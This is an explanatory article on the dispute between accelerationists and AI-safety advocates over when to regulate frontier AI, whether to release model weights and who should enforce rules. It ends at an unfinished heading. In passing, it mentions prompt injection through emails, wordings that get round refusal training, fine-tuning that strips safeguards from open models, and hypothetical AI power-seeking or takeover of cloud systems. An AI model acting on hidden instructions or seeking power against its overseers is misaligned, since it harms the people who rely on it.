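# Accelerationists and AI-safety advocates on regulating frontier AI: when to make rules, whether to release model weights, and whom to trust with enforcement

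## The two camps and the three questions they dispute

Since 2022 the people who build, fund and study artificial intelligence (AI) have argued about how far to restrain its most powerful systems. Accelerationists want developers to build AI quickly and spread it widely, with few rules. AI-safety advocates want limits on the most capable systems, which they think could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. The limits they propose range from compulsory tests to a complete ban.

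The two camps disagree on three questions: when governments should make rules for frontier AI, whether developers should release the strongest models for anyone to download, and whom to trust with enforcement. People within each camp also disagree with one another on all three.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began on Twitter, where a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes a mixed response, with several readers asking what e/acc was. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Many effective altruists consider human extinction from AI one of the gravest risks of the century.

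The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) mocked AI safety before they set out their theory. Beff Jezos recalled in a March 2023 audio discussion, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), that they met in online conversations about the meaning of life, "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. In July 2022, Jezos argued from physics and evolution in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that free competition finds the uses of a new technology better than central control can.

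In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then the movement had wealthy supporters. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. The following summer Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) listed the term, with a definition that stresses development "as quickly as possible without any restrictions". Here, "accelerationist" also covers the many people who argue for faster AI development but have never used the label.

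### "Doomer" and "decel"

Opponents of AI-safety advocates use both words for them. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist", which Cambridge Dictionary defines as someone who thinks new technologies are developing so fast that they will probably cause serious problems, and who wants to slow them deliberately. The dictionary's example, from a November 2023 TechCrunch article, describes a milder view than the insult implies, saying that decels "are still in favor of building new AI tech" but want more care.

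"Doomer" is older than the AI dispute. In the 2000s it referred to people on internet forums who expected society to collapse when oil ran short, and around 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a gloomy young man who had given up. AI researchers separately used "p(doom)" for the probability that AI leads to a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. "Doomer" was in open use as an insult by November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Fortune (2023) reported that week that Andreessen had reposted a thread started by a manufacturing executive, Matt Parlmer, who told "doomer people" that they had taken their chance with "this ridiculous stunt".

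The word runs together beliefs that have little to do with each other. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, separates three:

- Extinction caused by AI is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. Many researchers and several heads of AI companies hold this view.
- Extinction is highly probable, but worth trying to avert. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds this view.
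- Extinction is inevitable, and there is no point in trying. Hardly anyone in the AI debate holds this view, though it is what "doomer" often means in arguments about the climate.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has attacked "apocalyptic cults" that leave people feeling helpless. The AI researcher François Chollet shares this complaint, as The Decoder reports in *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. The complaint is about the effect on listeners, so it could be right even if few advocates are fatalists. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the label "doomer" turns a conclusion, which evidence might change, into an identity and then into a tribe.

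People's policy preferences can't be inferred from their estimates of the danger. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power within a century. Bengio, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 20% in July 2023, signed a call to pause the largest training runs. Dario Amodei put it at 25% in September 2025, and he runs Anthropic, an AI company that trains some of the strongest models in the world. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put it at 12% in August 2025 and wants to speed up some technologies and not others.

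### Factions among the accelerationists

Members of e/acc hold the most sweeping position, treating technological progress as a moral goal. Jezos even disclaimed any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, meaning that life and mind need not stay human.

Investors and executives who oppose most rules tend to make more practical arguments. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP guide to the dispute, puts Andreessen and Tan in this group, along with former White House AI adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia. Tan argues that small companies cannot afford to comply with safety rules. Others in the group accuse safety advocates of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals.

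Advocates of open models care most about access. They want researchers, startups and ordinary users to be able to run and alter powerful AI themselves, without a handful of companies deciding who may use it. Willison (2026) quotes an open letter from July 2026 that appeals to the tradition of open-source software to support this position. LeCun belongs to this group, and his doubts about existential danger make him an ally of the investors. But a person can support open release and still accept a good deal of regulation in other areas, such as how hospitals or banks use AI.

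### Factions among the safety advocates

The people who want a ban or a pause differ over how long it should last and how far governments should go to enforce it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. Yudkowsky wanted far stronger measures, and wrote in TIME that the danger might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line that Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) quoted. Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares told the radio network NPR that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI from killing everyone, according to Kaste (2025).

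A larger, quieter group would let development continue under supervision. Its members want the law to require testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour before a model is released to the public. Some would also require developers to get a licence to train or release a model. Most of the legislation in dispute since 2023 comes from this group.

Staff at the AI companies formed a newer faction in July 2026, when 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing the improvement of the strongest models without stopping it. The signatories wanted the means to carry out a slowdown rather than an immediate one, because no company or country will slow down alone while its competitors carry on.

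### Between the camps

Two positions fit neither camp. Buterin's defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a proposal to speed up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation over those that favour attack and control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating "AI as normal technology". They think AI, like electricity, is very important but will change society slowly, because organisations and laws take decades to adapt. They therefore prefer building up society's defences to restricting who may have the technology. They reject both the forecast of imminent superintelligence and the idea that AI needs no policy.

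The companies are harder to place. AFP's guide names Amodei as the leading "doomer" inside the industry and puts OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle. Vox reserves "doomer" for people who think extinction is all but certain unless AI is radically constrained. It places Anthropic between the two camps and OpenAI, Meta and Google closer to the accelerationists. The two outlets use different criteria. Critics accuse Amodei of hypocrisy because he sounds like a safety advocate while his company's products look like those of the accelerationists.

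### Who stands to gain

People on every side have money at stake.

- **Investors.** Venture capitalists profit when the startups they own grow quickly, and rules add cost and delay. eNCA notes that Andreessen and his allies lavishly fund political committees, which support Republicans and Democrats who promote AI growth.
- **Chipmakers.** Nvidia sells the processors on which developers train and run AI. It earns more when more people train more models, open or closed, and a slowdown would cut its sales.
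- **Closed laboratories.** Companies that sell access to their models lose customers to free alternatives, and a large company can bear the fixed cost of compliance more easily than a small one. Strict rules could therefore help them, which is why opponents suspect regulatory capture. The same rules could delay their own products. Anthropic, which was heading for a stock market listing in 2026, was also leading an effort to match the accelerationists' political spending.
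- **Safety funders.** Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pay for much of the safety movement and were early investors in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Sacks calls the network of donors and advocates the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Some of the money buys attention: a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator brought the British nonprofit ControlAI 1.6 million views, against about 8,000 for everything on its own channel over 2025 and 2026.

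People have questioned each other's motives since the dispute began. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, when Musk backed a pause in 2023, some people in the industry suggested that he wanted time for his own laboratory to catch up. Such an interest is a reason to look for evidence from someone who does not share it, but it does not prove an argument wrong. Both camps have such interests, so their existence does not favour either side.

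### Frontier models and how to define them in law

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. That level changes, so a law that covers "frontier models" must define them by something measurable. Legislators have two main choices of what to measure.

A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For the usual kind of language model a rough formula gives the total:

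training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of six comes from the operations each parameter takes part in for each token: about two when the model processes the token and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵. Doubling both numbers gives 2.4 × 10²⁵, and the rule would apply.

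The developer can do this calculation before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the chips and electricity used. But FLOP measure the computation used in training, not how dangerous the model is. Better methods produce the same ability from fewer operations. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, can make a small model more capable than its own FLOP total would suggest.

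A capability threshold applies to models that show a given dangerous ability in tests. The computer scientist Dawn Song, in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, mentions two such tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents have found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. A capability threshold targets the danger itself, but nobody can apply it until a model exists to test. A poorly designed test can miss an ability that a skilled user would later draw out, and someone has to decide what counts as failing. A regulator can also combine the two kinds of threshold, using compute to choose which models to test and capability to decide what happens to those that fail.

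### Open weights

A model's weights are its learned parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A closed laboratory keeps them on its own servers and lets customers send in requests. A developer that releases open weights publishes them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Strictly, "open source" also requires the code and information about the training data, which many developers of "open-source" models do not publish. With only the weights, a user can adapt the model but cannot reproduce its training.

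Releasing model weights is permanent in practice. The developer can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's machines, which work without any connection to the developer. If someone finds a dangerous use a year later, a corrected version helps only where people choose to install it.

Safeguards are also hard to maintain once a model's weights are released. A closed laboratory trains its model to refuse harmful requests, screens requests and answers with separate filters, and can close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters and has no account to lose. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but a modest amount of further training can undo this.

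The same features make released weights appealing. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, a researcher can examine the model's inner workings, and no supplier can raise the price or cut off a customer for political reasons.

### Where each camp began

The table gives the answers that people in each camp usually started from.

| Question | Accelerationists | AI-safety advocates |
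|---|---|---|
| When should governments regulate frontier AI? | After specific harms appear, and mostly through existing law | Before release, and for some advocates before training |
| Should developers release the weights of the most capable models? | Yes | Not above a dangerous level of capability, or only after testing |
| Who should hold the power to restrain AI? | Markets, courts and users, with little new power for governments | Governments, and eventually an international body |

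On timing, much depends on whether AI will do visible, limited damage before it can do irreversible damage. If it will, legislators can wait and write better rules. The argument over weights depends largely on how much risk a released model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools (its marginal risk), and on whether defenders gain as much from the release as attackers. On enforcement, people disagree about whether to fear unsupervised companies more than a government that controls such a powerful technology.

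Some people side with one camp on some questions and with the other camp on the rest, and a company's label can mislead readers about its positions. Anthropic did not sign the July 2026 letter supporting open weights, but it said in its reply that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison.

Later events also changed many people's first answers. In 2023, Semafor noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the pause letter. Three years later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) observed that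 many of the most important figures in AI policy wanted to believe both the case for slowing down together and the case for beating China in a race, even though the two contradict each other.

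## 2022 to 2023: the first arguments for and against early rules

In July 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Beff Jezos posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points arguing from thermodynamics that governments should leave new technology to the market. Public argument over AI rules grew loud only the following year, when accelerationists with no interest in physics made several of the same points, so it helps to separate the parts of the notes that depend on the physics from the parts that don't.

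### From thermodynamics to the free market

Jezos argues in five steps:

1. Living things capture free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy, which is roughly disorder. Physics makes futures in which matter does this well exponentially more likely. Jezos takes this from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation".
2. Evolution is a special case of this process. Intelligence is a faster version of it, because an organism that spots patterns finds resources sooner.
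3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Under capitalism, resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. By Fisher's theorem, a population adapts faster when its members vary more in fitness. A civilisation should therefore keep up the variety of its companies, technologies and ideas.
5. Regulators suppress variety to make society easier to control. They also control it badly, because they see only part of it and model it crudely. They should let the system adapt by itself.

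The physics in the first step is sound but too narrow to support Jezos's argument. England built on the result that the more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run backwards. That explains why a burnt log never reassembles itself. It doesn't imply that futures producing more entropy are more likely, because the likelihood of each future also depends on starting conditions and obstacles. Entropy also doesn't measure anything people value. A wildfire releases in hours the energy that a forest took decades to store, but that doesn't make the fire better than the forest.

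The third step is stronger, because markets do process information. When a price rises, sellers learn that buyers want more without an official having to find out first. But a company earns money from what its customers will pay for, which is not the same as what civilisation needs. If an AI developer's model helps a stranger build a weapon, the victims' losses do not appear in the developer's accounts.

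### What Fisher's theorem covers

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher stated that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. He insisted that this was exact, although, as *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) explains, it holds exactly only under very restricted assumptions. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* lists two of them, an infinitely large population and no mutation. For organisms that simply copy themselves, the theorem then takes this form:

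Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Here w is an individual's fitness (its number of offspring), w̄ is the population average, and Δw̄ is the change in that average after one generation. The proof starts from the fact that a type with share p and fitness w has share p × w / w̄ in the next generation. Averaging fitness with these new shares gives the old average of w², divided by w̄. Subtracting w̄ leaves the variance in fitness divided by w̄.

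Suppose half the population has one offspring each and the other half has three. Mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean should rise by 0.5. The shares become a quarter and three quarters, and the mean does rise to 2.5. A generation later the shares are a tenth and nine tenths, the mean is 2.8, and the variance has fallen from 1 to 0.36.

The falling variance is a problem for Jezos because selection uses up the variety he wants to preserve. An unregulated market can also lose variety when one company buys or outlasts its rivals. In biology, mutation supplies new variety, but mean fitness is then certain to rise only when mutation rates are very low. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives Fisher's theorem from the more general Price equation, which has an extra term for how offspring differ from their parents, and that term can be negative.

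Fisher's claim also covered only the part of the change in fitness that comes from selection while the environment stays constant, as *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) sets out. Actual fitness can fall if competitors improve or the climate shifts. Frank (2011) notes in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* that nearly everyone took the theorem to describe a population's long-term path, and that later work showed Fisher never intended this. Jezos makes the same mistake as many biologists did, and it matters because he wants the theorem to describe a civilisation's long-term path.

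The algebra applies to anything that multiplies at different rates, including companies. But "fitness" then means growth, so a fraud that spreads quickly counts as very fit. The fourth step therefore supports only the weaker, though sensible, point that selection requires variety.

### Goals, survival and mistakes that nobody can undo

Jezos derives a goal from these tendencies, writing that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. One reader replied below the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor is right about the nitrogen cycle, but that gives the woman no reason to die. Similarly, a description of how matter tends to behave doesn't establish what people should do. And if the tendency were as strong as Jezos believes, there would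 be little need for a movement to promote it.

Jezos also has a reason that does not depend on thermodynamics. He wants more intelligence and consciousness in the universe, and thinks both must leave biological bodies to spread to the stars. That goal is a value, which people can accept or reject. It also explains why he is calm about whether selection would spare humans, a question that alarms most people. Fisher's formula does not imply that the less fit will survive. In the example above, mean fitness rose because the slower-breeding type shrank from half the population to a tenth in two generations. Jezos answers that humans would never have appeared if every ancestral species had feared its own offshoots. This is true, but most of those species are now extinct. He adds that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but gives no evidence.

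A better accelerationist answer is that AI systems currently spread by pleasing the people who pay for them, so competition favours useful and obedient ones. This protects people as long as they choose which systems to use and can tell good behaviour from an imitation of it. That protection would fail if AI systems came to control resources of their own.

Another difficulty is that trial and error requires survivors who can learn from the errors. When one restaurant goes bankrupt, the others can learn from it. But a civilisation that took a 1% risk of destruction every year would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of lasting a century, however much it gained in the good years. Jezos likes the idea of an archipelago of "network states", each with its own system of government, whose competition would show which systems work. That would provide the many separate trials that selection requires,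 but it would not help against an engineered virus or an AI beyond human control, because neither would stop at a border.

Most AI failures can be reversed. A company can fix a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, and it will probably learn more from the complaints than from a year of planning. The objection from irreversible failure therefore supports rules only for a small class of dangers.

### The argument from dispersed knowledge

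The fifth step does not depend on physics. Jezos thinks regulators anticipate the first effect of a rule, perhaps the second, and miss the rest. He also thinks that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that one corrupt person at the top can spoil the whole system. In his view, even a state that watched everything would fail, because its officials could only use models simple enough for a human to understand.

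The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning in the 1940s. The facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people, many of whom couldn't write them down. Prices make those facts usable, but a planning office cannot collect them. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) cites Hayek and concludes that the centre "knows nothing".

Hayek argued against having a central office decide what everyone should produce. A regulator who requires a developer to test whether its model can help design a pathogen needs to know much less than such an office would. The relevant knowledge is also less scattered, since a handful of laboratories held most of it in 2023 and a law could require them to share it.

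Yet some of this knowledge is scattered, because users keep finding abilities in AI models that the developers missed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said "You have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do, a remark that safety researchers themselves quoted in 2023. Both camps can use that fact, because it means that no regulator or laboratory can find everything in advance, as Jezos would expect, and that some dangerous abilities will come to light only after a million people have them.

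### Andreessen's case for speed

Marc Andreessen gave accelerationism a policy programme in June 2023. His essay responded to what he called a "hysterical freakout" in Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that large companies and startups should be allowed to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", with no protection from competitors for the large companies and no government assistance for the startups. He wanted open-source developers to face no regulatory barriers. He also wanted governments to work with companies to use AI for defence against crime, terrorism and disease, and to make the West dominant in the technology.

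He dismisses extinction as a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it has no desires, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of the essay, objects to the word "controlled". A system does not have to be alive to do something its makers did not intend. For example, language models have generated fake court cases and assurances that the cases were real, though nobody designed them to.

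Andreessen also asks what testable hypothesis the safety advocates have and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near, which is his best point against them. Experimenters can test for some dangers, for example by checking whether a model helps a non-expert make a biological weapon. But a prediction that a future system will escape human control is much harder to test before the system exists.

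Andreessen agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but says that hacking, bank theft and bioweapons are already crimes and that he knows of no proposed bad use that is legal. He wants governments to prosecute these crimes and use AI to prevent them. He also argues that AI is only "math and code", so stopping its spread would take a tyranny. His approach works well for fraud, but less well for an attack that kills so many people that punishing the attacker afterwards achieves little. It also doesn't address developers who make a dangerous model by accident and commit no crime.

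In his October 2023 manifesto, Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so slowing it down causes deaths, and letting those people die "is a form of murder". His main example of harmful delay is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States never built most of them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have reason to think it safe. He would discard the principle altogether.

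The comparison is useful because the victims of excessive caution are hard to see. Nobody can name the person whom an unbuilt power station would have saved from polluted air. But Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* accused Andreessen of fighting a straw man. The safety advocates' proposals in 2023 were mostly about the largest general-purpose models and would not have applied to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. This objection to Andreessen's argument is weaker the more that general-purpose models do such research.

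Andreessen's argument also omits the lives that a pause might save. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and a pause delayed this by six months. The pause would then lead to 500,000 deaths, or one sixteen-thousandth of the world's 8 billion people. If it also lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than were lost to the delay, even without counting future generations. Andreessen would say that the chance is already zero, and others would doubt that six months could change it. Both claims need evidence, which Andreessen does not provide by calling delay murder.

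Andreessen's remaining argument is about China, whose Communist Party he describes as wanting AI for "authoritarian population control, full stop". He thinks the greatest risk of AI is that China wins and the West does not. A rule that binds only American developers could give Chinese ones an advantage. However, he also wants open-source AI to spread freely, and Chinese companies can download an open model as easily as anyone else. Anyone who wants both open models and a Western lead has to explain why the West would stay ahead. One possible answer is that the lead depends more on skills, chips and the speed of the next advance than on any one model, but Andreessen does not develop it.

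Andreessen had a financial stake in the outcome. TIME reported that his firm had invested in 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten in 2023. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer listened to him and had invited him to an expert forum on AI that month.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Safety advocates made their first large public demand in March 2023, when the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) proposed a six-month halt to training models beyond GPT-4. The halt was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce.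 AI research outside the race for larger models would continue.

The letter opened with more than 1,100 signatures (Kahn, 2023), including those of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The total later passed 31,000, but no major laboratory paused.

The text leaves serious practical gaps, with no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" and no method for verifying a pause. It calls for systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of a criminal trial, and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Nobody knew at the time what evidence would meet that standard. The precedents it cites are human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. These cases show that societies sometimes hold back from what they could do, but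 none involved a product that companies were already selling to millions of customers.

The Future of Life Institute letter also recommended measures that did not depend on a pause: dedicated AI regulators, tracking of powerful models and large stocks of computing power, an auditing system, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. These proposals outlasted the call for a pause, and legislators spent the next three years arguing about most of them.

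On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement asked for no specific measures. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people in the field had signed it. CIO Dive reported that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Kevin Scott of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and that nobody from Amazon had signed.

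The heads of the leading laboratories endorsed a warning about extinction that did not commit them to any action, two months after they declined to sign a letter that would have stopped their work. Andreessen argued that they were claiming credit for the importance of what they were building, and that people should "watch their actions, not their words". But someone who sincerely feared extinction might also keep building, believing that a less careful competitor would otherwise get there first. Whatever their motives, the statement made extinction a respectable subject for legislators but did not help them decide what to do.

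### A proposal for regulating the frontier

The first detailed answer came in July 2023 with *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all agree with everything in it. The paper concentrated on models that could endanger public safety on a large scale, for example by letting a non-expert make a new biological weapon, and gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation would not be enough.

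- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance improves smoothly as it grows, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Language models became able to unscramble words or answer questions in Persian only beyond a certain size, although researchers dispute how sudden such jumps really are. Abilities can also appear after release. Users found that simply asking a model to reason step by step made it noticeably better at solving problems.
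- **Unsafe deployment.** Developers cannot reliably make a model refuse harmful requests. Users find wordings that get round its training, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will then follow. The same skill is often useful or harmful depending on facts that the developer never sees, such as whether the person in an altered photograph agreed to it.
- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished one cost very little. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week other people had posted them online. In March a Stanford team spent less than $600 to train LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model and get a rough imitation of ChatGPT, though later research found that such copies fell short of the original.

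These problems reinforce one another. If a developer releases a model without knowing what it can do, and copies spread within a week, a regulator who steps in after the first harm can no longer control the model. This is a much stronger argument for acting before release than a general appeal to uncertainty. But it depends on models developing dangerous abilities, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that no model of the time appeared to have them.

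Their proposal has three parts. Experts, companies and civil society would develop safety standards, which could later become law. Developers would report to the government what they were building, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. The options for making developers comply range from voluntary certification, through a regulator with the power to fine, to licensing.

Under the standards, a developer would assess a model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. A chatbot that knows some school biology could be released without restriction. An assistant able to design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture should not be released, and the developer should consider deleting it. If the assessment left serious doubt, the developer would release the model with extra monitoring for perhaps a year. After any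 release, the developer would run a lighter assessment every few months.

Accelerationists attacked the licensing proposal most. Governments already license airlines, drug makers, banks and power stations. Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly to train one, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally first. They proposed licensing only for the most dangerous activities and thought it would be excessive for the AI of 2023.

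They acknowledged that rules slow down useful work, including work on safety, and that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them. They also warned that a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse its control, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may end up serving it, which is the regulatory capture Andreessen had predicted a month earlier. The two sides thus named many of the same dangers in 2023 but disagreed about whether carefully designed rules could contain them.

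### Early rules and late rules

In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technologies. While a technology is young, governments can change its course cheaply but don't know which changes it needs. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues could not define a frontier model precisely enough for a law, and they knew of no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous. They warned that hasty rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. They also feared "regulatory creep", in which officials expand the list of dangerous abilities until the rules burden everyone. Andreessen thought creep was inevitable because he had watched social media companies agree to remove the worst material and then face continual demands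 to remove more.

Delaying regulation also has drawbacks, because businesses build their products on a model, investors count on its revenue, and both will lobby against any change. Open weights are a worse problem, since no later law can recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action", because regulators take years to set up and AI was advancing faster than that.

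Their proposal points towards a partial way out. Governments can start with measures that produce knowledge, such as reporting and the development of tests, and hold off on licensing until the tests find something. A reporting duty imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and it shortens the wait for a good rule if the danger is real. Accelerationists can object that an agency created to collect reports will soon want the power to refuse permission, and safety advocates can object that a sudden jump in ability might come before licensing does. The time between the first clear warning and the first irreversible harm was therefore central to the dispute. Neither camp could give a figure for it in 2023, though researchers later built formal models of the choice of when to regulate.

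## 2023 to 2024: whether powerful models should be free to download

In July 2023 Meta, one of the world's largest AI developers, released the weights of Llama 2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and let most businesses use them for free. Meta's first LLaMA model had spread through a leak, but this release was deliberate. No American law required Meta to test the models first. Over the next year the two camps argued about whether developers should stop releasing weights once models reached a certain level of capability.

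### Hotz against Leahy

In 2023 George Hotz debated Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, for about 90 minutes, with Tim Scarfe as moderator. Hotz became known for hacking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, and later founded a company that builds computers for running AI at home. Leahy had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published some of the first large open language models.

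Hotz expected machines to overtake people and thought intelligence "very dangerous". He feared a small group having a superintelligence when he had none. He compared this to a chicken farm, where one farmer rules many chickens because he is cleverer. In this comparison, everyone else would be the chickens if governments reserved the best models for trusted organisations. He wanted an AI on his own computer to protect him from spam and manipulation, because he did not think Google or OpenAI would ever be on his side.

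Hotz mainly argued that many competing AIs would check one another. He first resisted Leahy's claim that a system pursuing almost any goal will seek power, then accepted it. In chess, for example, a queen is useful whatever the plan. But Hotz said that a system that seeks power may not get it. An AI a hundred times smarter than anything else could take over Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but it would fail if an equally strong AI guarded Azure's security. Hotz thought that thousands of inconsistent AIs would pull society in every direction and never agree to destroy it.

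Leahy replied that the AIs could fight and bargain among themselves and leave people out without having to agree on any such thing, as people stopped keeping horses for transport once they had cars. He also doubted that the balance would hold. Hotz believed that a new algorithm might give its owner a tenfold advantage but never a millionfold one. Leahy pointed out that advantages multiply, since someone with a brilliant AI that runs on one small computer can buy a thousand computers, run a copy on each, and have the copies work on making themselves more efficient.

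Leahy challenged Hotz to make a model that nobody could trick. Hotz said this was impossible, especially against a stronger intelligence. His answer damaged his case because it implied that an AI at home would protect its owner only from attackers no stronger than itself.

Leahy tried to find a capability that Hotz would not release. He asked what Hotz would do if the two of them discovered a much better algorithm in a basement. Hotz said he would post it on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, because the federal authorities would seize it if he kept it secret. He accepted that people who want humanity to die out would get it too, and said that the encrypted messenger Signal is a great good even though terrorists use it. Leahy then asked about a device that anyone could build from kitchen tools and that would destroy the universe. Hotz answered that everybody in such a world was dead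 anyway, and that he would rather die than accept the "unbelievable degree of tyranny" needed to stop people from building it.

Hotz therefore rejected any capability threshold above which weights should stay closed. Leahy accepted one, and wanted to act even earlier, with a temporary cap on the FLOP used in training. Hotz thought Leahy's cap was much too low, but he proposed that no organisation should control 51% of the world's computing power, and he was willing to consider a limit of 20%.

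The limit on computing power serves Hotz's purpose better than open release does. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, but chips are expensive. When a developer publishes a model, a hobbyist can run one copy and a company with 100,000 machines can run 100,000, so they don't gain equal power from the same knowledge.

Leahy also made concessions. He put the chance that GPT-4 by itself threatened human existence at roughly zero, called Hotz's arguments for a higher cap "very reasonable", and agreed that it would be terrible for a government to have sole control of advanced AI. He argued for a low cap on the grounds that nobody understood how intelligence grows with computation, so humanity should wait a few years and find out.

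### Verdon against Leahy

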